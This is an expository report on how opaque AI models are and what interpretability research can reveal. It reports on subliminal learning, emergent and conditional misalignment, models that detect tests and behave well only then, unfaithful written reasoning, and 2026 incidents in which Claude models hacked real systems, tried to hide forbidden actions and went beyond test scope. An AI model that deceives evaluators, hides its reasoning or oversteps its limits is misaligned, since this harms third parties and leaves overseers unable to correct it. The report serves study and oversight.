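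Complexity can also cause two kinds of opacity, which the philosopher Anders Søgaard (2023) calls inference-opacity, not knowing why a network gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opacity, not knowing how the training data led to the weights. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to stop taking a medicine. An engineer might find and suppress the internal activity that triggers this advice without learning which training documents it came from. Another engineer might trace the advice to a bad website in the training data and still not know how the model uses what it learned.

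Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, widen the second idea to everything the weights do during training. They point to three causes:

- Weights start at random values, and a small difference at the start can grow, much as a ball on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side.
- Each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced.
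- The same update rule has different effects on different data.

A network without these properties would learn in a fundamentally different way, so Stein and Raidl think some of the opacity may be irreducible. Training is still predictable in some respects. For example, the loss of language models falls smoothly as they get larger, although their scores on many tests jump abruptly.

The developer of a large language model can answer some questions about it exactly and others hardly at all.

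| Question | How well the developer can answer it |
|---|---|
| What data, code and loss produced the model? | Exactly, from its own records |
| What is the value of each weight, and what numbers arise inside the model for a given input? | Exactly, by reading the file or running the model |
| How often does it solve coding problems, or refuse to help with a weapon? | Approximately, by testing |
| What will it do with inputs unlike the tests? | By extrapolating from the tests |
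| What rule led it to a particular answer? | Rarely, and then only in part |
| Which training examples gave it a particular habit? | Rarely, and then only in part |

Developers can use testing to estimate how often a model fails, but only with limited precision. If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in a thousand times. At close to that rate, a chatbot that holds ten million conversations a day could still fail in about 10,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble what users ask.

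### A network that adds

A developer can know every weight in a model, even a tiny one, without knowing the procedure it uses to produce its answers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum reaches 113 or more. For example, 60 + 70 gives 17.

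The network was a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with one layer and roughly 226,000 weights. There are only 12,769 possible questions, and it trained on 30% of them. The researchers therefore knew every example, every weight and the correct answer to every question the network could face. A programmer would solve the task with one addition and, if necessary, one subtraction. The network learned to do it with trigonometry:

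1. It places each number on a circle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ goes to the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network represents that angle by its cosine and sine. At $k = 14$, the number 60 lands at 156.1° and 70 lands at 242.1°.
2. It adds the two angles by multiplying cosines and sines. If $\theta$ is the angle of $a$ and $\varphi$ is the angle of $b$, the standard identities are:
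$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$
$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi$$
In the example, 156.1° and 242.1° make 398.2°, which is the same direction as 38.2°.
3. It compares the result with every possible answer $c$ by computing $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This reaches its maximum of 1 when the angles match. The number 17 sits at 38.2°, so it gets a 1.
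4. It does this at five frequencies and adds the results, with weights $\alpha_k$:

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k \in \{14,\,35,\,41,\,42,\,52\}} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The model outputs the answer with the highest score. One frequency would not be enough, because at $k=14$ the wrong answer, 25, scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, 17. The other frequencies separate the two answers. The scores for 60 + 70, with every $\alpha_k$ set to 1 for simplicity, are as follows.

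| Frequency | Answer 17 (correct) | Answer 25 | Answer 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer does better than 33 (its mirror image, 1, ties with it), so 17 wins comfortably.

The researchers had good evidence that the network works this way. The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and the loss fell when they replaced those scores with the formula's. Deleting any of the five frequencies clearly damaged performance, while deleting others did not. The explanation is still incomplete, because 79 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network do not closely fit the single-frequency pattern that describes the rest. Nanda and colleagues also say the analysis took a great deal of manual work, and K3.1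 Pro is about twelve million times larger than the network they studied.

They could also explain part of how training had produced the procedure. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the examples. Over the next 8,000 passes, it developed the trigonometric procedure but still did poorly on questions it had not seen. Its performance on those questions then rose sharply as training removed the memorised answers. A developer who watched only the test results would have seen no improvement for thousands of passes, followed by a sudden jump.

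Researchers may also fail to find a network's procedure because they use the wrong tools. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime found no such clear pattern and suggested that multiplication used a less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the lack of a clear pattern to the use of a mathematical transform suited to addition. The right transform shows that a network that multiplies modulo 113 converts multiplication into addition. Every nonzero number modulo 113 is a power of 3, so adding the exponents of two such numbers gives the exponent of their product.

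### The same data, a different procedure

Networks trained on the same task and data can learn different procedures, so someone who has studied one may not understand the others. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many networks to add modulo 59. Some used the procedure above, which the researchers call the Clock, while others used one that nobody had described before, the Pizza.

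A Pizza network also places both numbers on a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle, and works out which slice that point falls in. For one frequency the two scores are:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

With the extra factor, the Pizza's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are. At $k=1$, the factor is 1 when the numbers are equal. When they differ by 29, they sit almost opposite each other, so the halfway point is near the centre, where all the slices meet, and the factor falls to 0.03. In the Pizza network that the researchers examined most closely, a single circle got only 32.8% of sums right, but the whole network got them all right because it combined several circles that fail on different pairs.

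Test results therefore could not distinguish the two kinds of network, but the researchers could tell them apart by looking inside. In the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from one circle, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

The strength of attention, the part of a transformer that lets it draw on some tokens more than others, mostly determined which procedure a network learned. Networks with strong attention tended to learn the Clock and those with weak attention the Pizza, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. The random starting weights also mattered. Many networks learned neither procedure. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles. The paper doesn't explain how most of the others solved the task.

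The Clock and the Pizza can count as the same algorithm or different ones, depending on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same abstract algorithm, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a rough set of evenly spaced numbers and the groups together pick out one. This is a fair correction for a theorist, but it helps an auditor less, because the details in which the two differ determine which sums a damaged or half-trained network would get wrong.

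If a mandate required developers to release data and code but not weights, an inspector could retrain the model, get the same test scores, and still be examining a network that works differently from the one on sale.

### Traits hidden in numbers

An experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025) suggests that reading a language model's training data may not show what the model will learn. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. Software removed every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. A second copy of the same model, the student, then trained on 10,000 of the remaining lists without ever seeing the instruction. After training, the student named the teacher's favourite animal as its own more often than before. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

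Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and, with the best settings, in 50.4% after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The result depended heavily on the system prompt. When the researchers left out the model's usual prompt ("You are Qwen...") during the test, the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. When they trained and tested students with a prompt that named ChatGPT instead, the rate reached 97.9%.

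The effect can also persist over many generations of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) taught a model to prefer owls, trained a student on numbers it generated, and then trained each new student on the previous one's numbers, for ten generations in all. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, while the first students mentioned them in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%. These rates may not be typical, because the researchers picked two of the three teachers for having more output that passed the filter. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, so testing only those answers would have missed a preference that appeared with the prompt. Measurements of its internal activity still showed a shift toward the owl-preferring models on every question.

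Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million. They also found a much weaker effect between models that had different starting weights, data or architecture. When teacher and student were copies of one model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any student in the control group, and the median gain among those was 35 percentage points. When starting weights and the order of the data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

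Researchers can better predict which preferences a student will pick up when they have access to the teacher's internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect through steering vectors like those in the research on small analogs. The teacher's instruction acts roughly like such a vector, and the student learns a similar one from the numbers. For each of 16 animals, the researchers added the teacher's vector to an untrained copy and measured how often it then named the animal. That frequency predicted transfer fairly well (a correlation of 0.75), and preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer at all.

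Part of the signal is visible in the data. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number occurred. In the 160-million-weight models, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, compared with only 5% to 36% in a larger model family. An auditor could therefore find some of the signal by counting the numbers, but would need the models to know that unusually frequent numbers were linked to elephants.

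*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a hidden trait can pass from a judge model to a student model through scores alone. The student trains on its own text, which the judge only scores. Publishing that text would reveal nothing that the judge contributed. An outsider would also need the scores and the judge, and developers often use their own models as judges in post-training.

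### Bad code and bad character

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither secure code nor insecure code requested for educational purposes had this effect. An auditor who read the data would notice the security holes, but probably wouldn't predict that training on them would lead to malicious replies in conversation, or that an educational purpose in the requests would prevent this.

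*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose on all six tests, including by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 19.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, found the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, even though a reader would have found it less alarming.

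Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers made models more misaligned, and even the most upvoted answers had this effect to a lesser degree.

The same data also affects models differently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four models it tested, two from OpenAI and two large Qwen models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites another team that found no effect in the smaller Qwen3-32B. Someone with only the dataset could not have known which outcome to expect.

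Developers have some ways to detect, predict and correct misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that distinguish misaligned models from normal ones, sometimes before tests revealed a problem. Further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misbehaviour that training on insecure code had caused. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation.

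However, a repair can look more complete than it is. *Conditional misalignment (2026)* describes models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. They looked fine on standard tests, but the misalignment returned when the system prompt mentioned coding, and it was worse when the mixture contained more insecure code. This happened with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. To find the misalignment, a developer would have had to guess which prompt to try.

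In nearly all these experiments, researchers fine-tuned finished models on data chosen to provoke a problem, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong. Wang and colleagues tested a more realistic condition, in which models learned to cheat on real coding tasks. They saw no broad misalignment, but they did see more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

### Is opacity overstated?

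Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think the importance of technical opacity is "often overstated", because developers can disclose a lot about even the most opaque system. They give the example of a program Amazon built to screen job applicants, which it scrapped after tests showed that the program put women at a disadvantage. Amazon could see that the program was unfit for use without needing to know which internal steps caused the bias.

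Doboszewski and Elder make a similar argument about science. People trusted microscopes before they had a full theory of how the instruments worked, because microscopes kept giving results that could be confirmed in other ways. An opaque program can earn trust the same way, the two argue, but only if other methods independently check its results. A chatbot that writes software can meet this condition, since someone can run the software. The condition is harder to meet for a chatbot that gives life advice to millions of strangers, and harder still for a model whose behavior changes with the system prompt.

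People cannot fully explain their decisions either. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a suggestion by Zerilli and colleagues that demanding more explanation from machines than humans can give may be a double standard. A judge who refuses bail will state reasons, but nobody can verify that those reasons produced the decision. This comparison is a good objection to banning every system that its makers cannot explain. A model is in one respect easier to study than a judge, because researchers can give it the same case a thousand times and change one detail.

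But there are also reasons to ask more of a model than of a person. People have long experience of other people, so they can predict fairly well from someone's behavior in one setting how that person will behave in another. For example, they don't expect a mechanic who gives bad advice about brakes to recommend robbing a bank. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that such expectations do not carry over to language models. A flaw in a popular model's weights also reaches everyone who uses the model, which is many more people than one judge's bad habit affects in a single courtroom.

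Sometimes a developer can avoid the problem by choosing a simpler system. Wood and Rebera note that programs built from explicit rules are generally transparent and that small trained models may be. For decisions about bail or credit, a short formula might do nearly as well as a neural network, in which case a legislator could reasonably require the formula. Nobody has such a formula for holding a conversation or writing software. Even small trained models can be hard to understand, as the effort behind the modular-addition result shows.

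*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll and colleagues, 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an automated decision to account. It isn't sufficient because reading a program often does not reveal how it will behave, and publishing it does not prove that officials used it. In the American visa lottery, for example, applicants who had the code still could not tell whether someone had kept rerunning the draw until a friend won.

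An agency doesn't need to release its program, because it can use cryptography to prove that the result of a draw came from a program fixed in advance, while keeping that program secret. Before the draw, the agency publishes a short code computed from the program and its source of random numbers. The code does not reveal the program, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the program. After the draw, the agency can prove mathematically that the result came from the original program.

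Kroll and colleagues were writing mainly about programs that people had written. The first half of their argument is stronger for weights, which contain no readable steps. Under the second half, a company could use such a code to show regulators that the model it sells is the one inspectors tested, which publication alone does not show. But the method proves only that the company used the model it committed to, and that model may be dangerous.

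## How much interpretability research has revealed

Interpretability researchers try to work out a model's learned procedure from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Activations change with every token, while the weights stay fixed. All the methods below require white-box access, which makes activations easy to record, but interpreting them is hard.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
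|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from texts that people have labelled | A score for one concept, such as "this is a test" |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations without labels | A short list of active "features", which people then name |
| Attribution graph | One prompt and the token the model chose next | A diagram of the features that led to that token |
| Jacobian lens | Activations from one layer | A ranking of words |
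| Activation-to-text tool | Activations | A description in sentences |

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model distinguishes safety tests from real conversations. She collects examples of both, runs the model on them and saves the activations $h$ from one layer. A standard algorithm then looks for a list of numbers $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

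$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

close to 1 for the tests and close to 0 for the real conversations. Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If $h = (1.2,\ 0.4)$, $w = (2,\ -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, then $w\cdot h + b = 1.5$ and $p = 0.82$, so the probe classes the conversation as a test.

The developer tests the probe on conversations she kept out of its training. A good score shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but that information could be trivial, such as the length of the messages. The score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. To find that out, she has to change the activations, for instance by adding or subtracting a steering vector, and see whether the model behaves differently.

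*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recounts that before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly removed the recognition, so even 8% may be too low. Without access to the activations, the company might have accepted the 0% as accurate.

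A probe can find only what someone thought to label, so it would not have helped a developer who did not suspect that a model misbehaved when its prompt mentioned coding.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability is much harder because most neurons respond to several unrelated things instead of standing for one concept. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to superposition, meaning that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

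Two neurons can represent three concepts, such as Texas, poetry and food, if each concept moves the neurons' values in its own direction, with the three directions 120° apart. The reading for each concept is how far the values lie along its direction, with negative readings counted as zero. If only Texas is active, at strength 1, it reads 1 and the other two read −0.5, which counts as zero. If Texas and poetry are both active at that strength, each reads 0.5 and food still reads zero, so the right concepts register at half strength. If all three are active at that strength, they cancel out and nothing registers. The arrangement works as long as few concepts are active together, so a network can use it without performing much worse, as *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains.

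A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover the arrows. It turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list of features $f$, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$f = \max(0,\ W_1 h + b_1) \qquad \hat h = W_2 f + b_2$$

Training adjusts $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ to make this quantity small:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features, so most features are zero for any given token. (Developers also limit the size of $W_2$, since the network could otherwise shrink the penalty by making all the features tiny.) Researchers don't choose the concepts in advance, but name each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. One such name is "Texas".

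Sparse autoencoders can find concepts nobody was looking for. However, researchers usually judge them by their reconstruction error and number of active features, and neither measure shows whether the model uses the features they find. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and reduced the error, but Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that they could not tell how much a lower error mattered if it was still above zero.

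Researchers learned more by trying the features on practical tasks, where the results were mostly disappointing. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would outperform other probes on unfamiliar kinds of data, but it mostly did not. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. The failure on unfamiliar data matters more for safety, because developers can already measure how a model behaves on inputs that resemble their tests.

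### Attribution graphs

A list of active features does not show how a model gets from one to the next. Attribution graphs try to supply the connections. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, sets out the method, which Lindsey and colleagues applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024:

1. They trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what the model's neurons will output instead of rebuilding its own input. Theirs had 30 million features.
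2. For one prompt, they replaced the model's neurons with these features. They copied the attention patterns straight from the original. They also added error terms to make up the difference between the original and the replacement.
3. They calculated how strongly each active feature pushed later features, and finally the output, up or down.
4. They deleted the weak connections, grouped features with similar meanings by hand and drew the result as a diagram.

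For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the diagram showed a path from Dallas to Texas, and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The model apparently worked out the answer in two steps and used a memorised shortcut at the same time.

The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, it answered "Sacramento". They ran a similar test with a medical question about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned it, and the model suggested asking about disturbed vision.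 When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

These tests are good evidence that the features matter to the answer, but weaker evidence for the rest of the diagram. The researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some of the effects before that layer match the diagram automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

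"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts tried, though this is hard to quantify. Even the successes captured only a small fraction of what was happening in the model. Nobody can interpret the error terms, and because the method copies the model's attention patterns, it cannot explain why the model drew on one word and ignored another. Results also varied within a single kind of task. In some rhyming poems, features for the rhyme word were active before the model began the line, which suggests that it had planned the ending. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether the model had not planned ahead in the rest or the transcoder had missed the features.

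A quarter is impressive for a science that could explain almost nothing about commercial models a few years earlier, but it is a poor basis for certification. The researchers chose the prompts, most of them short, and each graph covers the choice of a single token, whereas an AI agent may produce many thousands in one task.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds differently from the small network that used trigonometry to add modulo 113. Lindsey and colleagues found two paths that run at the same time when it completes "36+59=":

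- **Rough size.** Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table. This activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. In this simplified picture, a rough estimate of 89 would have led to 85, which has the right last digit but is ten too low.

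The researchers then asked the model how it got its answer. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, but the description does not match the paths inside the model. The researchers repeated their analysis on the longer conversation, in which the model had to answer before explaining, and found the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to do sums through a separate process. Nothing in training forced the two to agree, so a false explanation need not be a lie. A regulator who asked a model how it makes decisions could get a fluent, conventional answer that was false.

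The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in texts that contain no written sums. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped the model predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a list of references, it was active where the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number is the number of years since 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model wrote 1998.

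The addition mechanism is one of the best-understood parts of a commercial language model, but the explanation of it still has a large gap. Before the features can add anything, the model has to recognise that a reference calls for addition and pick out the right numbers. Lindsey and colleagues leave how it does so to future work.

### Turning activations into words

In 2026 researchers turned to tools that produce words directly. Many of these tools are "lenses", which *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines as anything that turns activations into output that is partly interpretable to people and "maybe causally relevant".

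Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. If raising one activation in a middle layer by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer by 0.03, the entry for that pair is 3. The researchers compute this table at a large number of positions in text and take the average, $\bar J$. To read the activations $h$ in a new text, they calculate

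$$\text{word scores} = U\,\bar J\,h$$

where $U$ is the model's own last step, which turns the final layer's numbers into a score for every token. The words with the highest scores are those that the activations tend to make the model produce, now or later, whether or not it produces them in this text. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, compares them to words on the tip of the tongue.

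Anthropic calls the patterns the lens picks out the J-space. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers ask Claude what it is thinking about, its answer matches these patterns better than it matches the rest of Claude's activations. Claude can also activate the patterns when told to think about a topic. This is useful evidence that the lens picks out something real, but it is circular if the aim is to catch a model that misreports its own thoughts, so experiments that alter the patterns and measure the effect on behaviour are the better check.

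The method's weak point is its reliance on an average, because a pattern of activations can have one effect in most texts and a different effect in the text under study. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions also add enough noise to spoil the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, largely discards the clusters that give poor readings, and filters out words that appear for no good reason. In their tests, it was more reliable at finding the intermediate concepts behind an answer. They published the code and ready-made lenses, so outsiders can try the method on open-weight models.

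Even with a better average, a more basic limit would remain. Gurnee and colleagues describe the patterns that a model can put into words as a small set on top of much more automatic processing. A lens might show "Texas" between Dallas and Austin, but that word does not explain how the model got there. If the two paths for addition are part of the automatic processing, a developer would learn little about them from a lens.

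In activation-to-text tools, a language model receives another model's activations as input and describes them in sentences, such as "The model suspects it is being tested." These descriptions are much quicker to read than a diagram of features. But nobody fully understands the procedure the describing model has learned either, and it can write a plausible sentence that has no basis in the activations. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes this objection and adds that nobody can trace which part of the activations led to which part of the description.

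Researchers can test a tool that describes a model's activations by trying it on models in which they have planted a secret, or by checking whether another network can rebuild the activations from the description alone. Neither test shows whether a particular description of an ordinary model is true. The tools seem most useful for deciding where to look before running an experiment on the model.

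### Why two laboratories changed direction

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, partly because of the disappointing work on sparse autoencoders. The team would instead work on specific safety problems and measure progress with tasks that have a clear result. They write that the successes of the previous few years came from useful but very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach. They do not rule out that others could achieve it with more time and money.

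The team's leader, Neel Nanda, also led the study of the network that adds modulo 113, one of the most complete explanations of a neural network so far. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarises him as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". A forum post quotes Nanda as saying in the interview that he can't see a realistic world in which researchers understand enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

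One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the most important discoveries are nearly impossible to plan for. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and might have given up if they had considered only work that would be useful within ten years. This is a fair argument for continuing some ambitious research, but it gives legislators no reason to expect a full explanation of how models decide by any particular date.

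A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives several reasons. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going well. Models had also done things the company needed to explain, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. The company also wanted to predict how training would affect future models, and it could no longer count on catching problems by reading what models write.

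Anthropic now runs monitors in production that build on tools for turning activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. So the company with perhaps the most advanced interpretability tools uses them to supplement other safeguards and does not offer them as proof that a model is safe.

### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text faithfully recorded the learned procedure, most of the methods above would be unnecessary.

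A model's written reasoning is often an incomplete account of how it reached its answer. Bergmann describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers put hints about the correct answer into multiple-choice questions. The models often used a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a case of this by examining a model's internal computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that somebody had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the attribution graph showed that it had got this number by working backwards, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. For the square root of 64, which the model could calculate, it wrote 8 whatever they suggested. The researchers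 knew roughly what to look for, so the experiment does not show that they would find false reasoning in a long transcript with no clue to start from.

Both laboratories still use written reasoning. DeepMind's team considers it imperfect but surprisingly helpful, and most faithful on the most complex tasks. This fits the examples. A model can add two numbers in a single pass through its layers without writing anything down, so the explanation it writes afterwards may not describe how it got the answer. A long plan is harder to carry out without written notes, which people can read.

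The advantage shrinks as models do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Training can also make written reasoning less reliable. If a developer's scoring programs reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to produce it regardless of what it then does. DeepMind's team warns that a change in training could cause this by accident. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 disclosures, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic has exposed its models' reasoning to such pressure "quite a lot".

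Requiring developers to publish reasoning transcripts would therefore help outsiders most when models work on long, difficult tasks, and would probably help less with each new generation of models.

### What developers find when they investigate

Anthropic had to investigate its own models several times in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, had connected them to the real internet.

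The cases were hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which staff noticed only while gathering material for METR. The set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The company had access to all of the transcripts, but they held more text than people could read, so it relied on a model to read it.

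The investigators found out why the models had internet access, but it is less clear why the models used it to attack real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes what went wrong to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Those two faults are helpful descriptions of the models' behaviour, but they do not identify the training that produced it or the computation behind it.

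*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic who complained that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration cannot explain what happened there. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In both sets of tests, the model ran without the anti-hacking safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so the figure does not show how often customers would see such behaviour.

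### What a developer can certify

A developer can certify which weights it is running, how the model scored on specific tests and which monitors are in place. With more effort, it can show that a particular feature inside the model influenced a particular answer. It cannot rule out harmful tendencies that the tests missed, because nobody has a method for searching everything the model has learned to do.

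The risk assessments that companies publish therefore combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, details of how Anthropic trained the current ones, and the results of its alignment tests. Anthropic says the argument could fail if models recognise tests more often than it believes, if abilities change suddenly as models grow, or if misalignment that depends on context is harder to find than it expects.

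METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

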